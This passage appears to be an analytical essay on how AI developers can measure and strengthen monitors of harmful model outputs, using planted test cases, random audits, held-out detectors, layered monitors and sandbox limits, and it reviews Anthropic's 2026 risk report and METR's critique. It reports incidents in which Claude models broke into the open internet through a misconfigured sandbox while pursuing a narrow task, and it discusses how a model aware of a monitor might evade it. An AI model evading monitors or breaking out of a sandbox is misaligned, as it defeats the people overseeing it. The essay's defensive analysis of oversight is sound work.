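If the retest shows a decline, the developer also has to pay for new training data. Miyachi and Uys argue that fresh data and wide coverage of generators matter, along with the detector's design. BitMind's competition spreads the cost of the data and coverage among its participants. A developer can't easily share the cost this way for an unreleased model, because outsiders don't have access to it.

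### How can a developer find what its monitor missed?

Confirmed cases are a poor basis for measuring recall because many cases are never identified, as with synthetic borrowers, whom lenders rarely detect. A developer can instead plant staged harmful outputs among real ones and count how many the monitor catches. Even a small test would reveal a large decline in recall. A monitor with 98.7% recall would rarely miss more than one of 20 planted cases, while one with 64.2% recall would miss about seven on average.

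The arithmetic is correct, but the result applies only to harm that resembles the planted cases. The newest model should produce those cases, inside a sandbox, so that the test reflects its style. Even then, a model may write harmful code differently when asked to than when it does so unprompted.

Random audits can find kinds of harm that the testers didn't think of, but they are much worse at finding rare harm. If the monitor in the example has missed four harmful outputs, auditors would have to examine about half the unflagged outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An audit of 3,000 random outputs that finds no harm shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 harmful outputs in a million. Auditors can improve their chances by sampling more heavily from risky tasks, such as those that give a model access to passwords.

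Audits are better at finding outputs that never reached the monitor. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent used to locate the relevant transcripts missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August 2026 while gathering transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January, in that set.

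Other gaps of this kind have gone unnoticed for longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had overlooked and that affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same company report, Mowshowitz lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

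If a monitor receives only 90% of outputs and catches 98.7% of the harm in them, its overall recall is about 89%. Auditors should therefore draw their sample from a complete record of what the model did, not from the monitor's own log. The developer has to store that record securely, and it may contain users' private data.

Anthropic's wider scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that the scan has high recall. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

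### Which detectors should stay out of training?

A developer should keep at least one detector out of training and use it only to check the finished model. The RealGen experiment suggests that withholding a detector slows its decline but doesn't prevent it. One experiment with images is only moderate evidence that this applies to monitors, although Google's experience with a penalty for shortcuts also supports it.

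The rule can be hard to follow. Mowshowitz's list includes Anthropic exposing chain-of-thought reasoning to "grading pressure", meaning that training rewarded or penalised the model partly for what it wrote in that reasoning.

A developer that reserves a detector can't use all its evidence of harm to improve the model. If the reserved detector flags a model for deleting files without permission, the developer can look for the training task that encouraged this and correct it, but should not reward the model for satisfying the detector. Choosing the model version with the fewest flags would also gradually make the detector less useful, so the developer should consult it rarely.

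The evidence for hiding a detector from the model is weaker, because attacks designed against one deepfake detector often fooled others too. A developer can reasonably keep a monitor's instructions and test cases out of training data and files the model can read, but it should assume the monitor may still fail if the model learns about it. Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder unless the developer gives independent evaluators access.

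### Why judge outputs together?

A monitor can be much more reliable if it combines evidence from related outputs. Suppose the million outputs in the example come from 10,000 tasks with 100 outputs each, and all ten harmful outputs belong to one task. The developer sends a task to reviewers only if the monitor flags at least three of that task's outputs.

If its errors are independent, a monitor with 64.2% recall would then refer the harmful task more than 99% of the time. Only one or two harmless tasks would reach the reviewers, instead of about 1,000 false alarms.

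In practice, a harmless task that involves security work might set off many false alarms at once. The rule would also miss nearly all of the ten harmful outputs if they were spread over ten different tasks. The developer should therefore also compare tasks with each other, as Persona did with Canadian identity documents. Persona's success is good evidence that comparison helps, but harmful outputs may have less in common than those frauds, which were copies of a few printed designs.

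Waiting for several flags also gives the model time to do damage. A developer can accept that delay for actions that can be reversed, but should check irreversible ones, such as publishing a file, before they happen.

### When does a second layer help?

If their misses are independent, two monitors that each catch 90% of harmful outputs will together catch 99% when either can raise an alarm, but 81% when both must flag an output. If they miss exactly the same outputs, they will catch 90% under either rule.

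In Anthropic's two-stage search, Claude reviewed only the transcripts that the first scan had flagged. This reduces the number of cases to review, but the second stage can't catch anything the first one missed.

Developers should test all layers on the same planted cases and count the cases that every layer misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 cases. If their misses are independent, we would expect both to miss about ten of the same cases. If both miss the same 60, the second monitor catches only 40 of the first one's misses.

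Shrinking images weakened several of the four networks in BitMind's image detector at once, which is direct evidence for measuring whether detectors share weaknesses. Two AI monitors built from the same model could also share weaknesses, even with different instructions. A different kind of monitor costs more to build, and false alarms may nearly double if either monitor can raise an alarm.

### Limits on what an output can do

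The best-supported lesson from identity fraud is to rely less on appearances. A better image generator doesn't help a forger sign altered passport data, and a transfer limit reduces a forger's profit even if no one detects the forgery. The equivalents for an AI model are testing what its code does in a sandbox and restricting which systems it can reach.

In the example, a monitor with 64.2% recall misses 3.6 harmful outputs on average. If other restrictions independently stop nine out of ten of those from causing damage, only 0.36 cause damage on average. The developer gets most of the benefit of a much better monitor without recognising any more harmful outputs.

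Restrictions can fail too, as the four break-ins show. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

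A developer should therefore test its restrictions just as it tests its monitors, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before every run. That test takes little effort, but the restrictions can make an agent less useful. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation or install software, and one that needs approval for every change works slowly.

### What can an imperfect monitor still achieve?

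A monitor that misses a third of harmful outputs can still expose a persistent problem, so these recommendations could set too high a standard if they led developers to dismiss any such monitor. If a model makes three harmful attempts and the monitor has an independent 64.2% chance of catching each, there is a 95% chance that it catches at least one. The developer can then search for similar cases, as ABN AMRO did.

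A monitor can also expose harm long after it happens. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months later because it had kept the transcripts. The company could still notify the affected organisation and look for the same fault elsewhere.

Monitoring may also slow a model that is trying to avoid detection, since it would have to give up the quickest and most obvious methods. Deterrence is more speculative. Forgers may give up when they expect to lose more than they gain, but monitoring would deter a model only if the model had information about the monitor and the consequences of being caught affected its behavior. The evidence on identity fraud doesn't show that models meet these conditions. Telling a model that monitors exist without revealing how they work would preserve any deterrent effect.

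When a developer can reverse the harm, these benefits can justify using a weak monitor while the developer builds a better one. They are much less reassuring when one successful attempt is enough to cause irreversible harm, because the monitor in this example would miss the first attempt 36% of the time.

### How much do current safety claims depend on monitoring?

Anthropic's argument about its own models combines monitoring with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" and very unlikely to have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment. It also argues that safeguards, including monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes, would probably prevent catastrophe in several scenarios, though it considers this only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment.

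METR's assessment places less weight on the safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

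The conclusion that current risk is low therefore does not depend mainly on monitoring, so weaknesses in monitoring are less alarming today. But more capable models would remove the main reason for that conclusion, and Anthropic would then need better evidence that its models are aligned or that its safeguards work. The claim about covert capabilities may already depend partly on monitoring, because what a model can do unnoticed depends on how good the monitoring is.

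Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although METR says that the company made no redactions and that no conclusions changed during the publication review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, which the October reviewers did not have. If that access includes the monitoring systems, METR could plant test cases and directly measure recall on the newest model.
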